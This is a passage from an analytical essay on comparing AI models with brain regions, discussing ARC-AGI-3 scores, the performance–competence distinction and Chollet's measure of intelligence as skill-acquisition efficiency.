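The models that Han and colleagues tested averaged 81% to 85% in each of the four areas, and newer models can do much more. A single general model can now write, answer questions about pictures, and solve mathematical problems and unfamiliar kinds of puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 tests the last of these abilities with small interactive environments that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored below 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and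 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

These results support the conclusion of the argument from parts more than its premises. Psychologists associate the multiple-demand network with solving unfamiliar problems, so models have made rapid progress on what looked like the hardest item on the list. But developers achieved this by training general systems on a wide range of material, which improved the same system at many things, rather than by matching the remaining regions one by one and then connecting them.

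Adding a good part to a system doesn't guarantee that the rest of the system benefits, because the links between parts can still fail. In some of the 2024 models that couldn't compare simple shapes, the image part may have represented the shapes well enough without the language part being able to use that information.

### Performance and competence

Both sides of this debate rely on test scores, which can mislead. The psychologist Chaz Firestone explained why in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), using a distinction long familiar in research on language and children, between performance on a test and underlying competence. A child who knows how to count may still fail a counting test because the instructions are confusing.

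One objection to the argument from parts is that equal scores don't establish that a model has the same competence as the brain region. An image network may name a boat correctly because there is water around it. If so, the network matches IT cortex's performance on that picture but not its competence, and their scores would differ on a picture of a boat in a garage.

One reply is that competence can only be observed through performance. If a model keeps succeeding when testers change the background, viewpoint and style of picture, the simplest explanation is that it can recognise boats. The best image networks have passed many such tests. Another reply is that for some purposes only performance matters. A person who uses software to sort photographs needs it to sort them correctly, by whatever method.

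A model can fail a test even if it has the ability being tested. A model that fails to trace a line may be unable to follow it, or may follow it but be unable to describe the route in words. Likewise, if a model fails an arithmetic problem written in words after its language units are disabled, that doesn't show it has lost the ability to do arithmetic.

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6.2 Astra raise the same question of whether the adapted setup revealed an ability that the standard one hid, or supplied part of the solution itself. The answer depends on what kind of help the adapted setup gave. A general memory aid would be like giving a person a notebook, which most people would allow in a fair test, but they would probably object to hints about the puzzles themselves.

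### Skill and learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, raised a deeper objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Intelligence, on this view, is how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

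difficulty of generalising to the task / (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is an average over many tasks. Suppose two learners master a game with a difficulty of 8. If the first used 4 units of knowledge and experience and the second used 16, their scores would be 2 and ½, although they now play equally well.

If intelligence is the ability to learn new skills quickly, almost none of the comparisons between models and brain regions measure it. They test skills the model has already learned, usually after its weights have been fixed. A model could match every region of the cortex on these tests and still learn slowly. Large language models give some reason to expect this, since they need far more words than a child does to learn a language.

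But the comparison with people is less one-sided than the amount of training text suggests. Chollet's formula also counts prior knowledge against a learner, and evolution gave people a good deal of it. Both knowledge and experience count only as far as they help with the task. A trillion words of web text may contain very little that helps with a new game whose rules are unknown, so a model that works out such a game quickly deserves much of the credit a person would get.

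ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing intelligence on Chollet's definition than any comparison with a brain region does. Models went from scoring almost nothing on it to earning most of the available points in eight months. How much of that rise counts as intelligence on his definition depends on how much they practiced similar puzzles in training. Abilities acquired through heavy practice still matter just as much to anyone whose job or safety depends on what models can do.

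Chollet's distinction also weakens the opposite argument, that a model can't be intelligent because it fails at something a brain region does easily. In early 2026, the best models were far worse than six-year-olds at some visual puzzles. This gap in skill didn't show how quickly the models could have learned the puzzles with suitable training. Similarly, someone with face blindness fails at a task that modern phones can do, but people don't take this as a sign of low intelligence.
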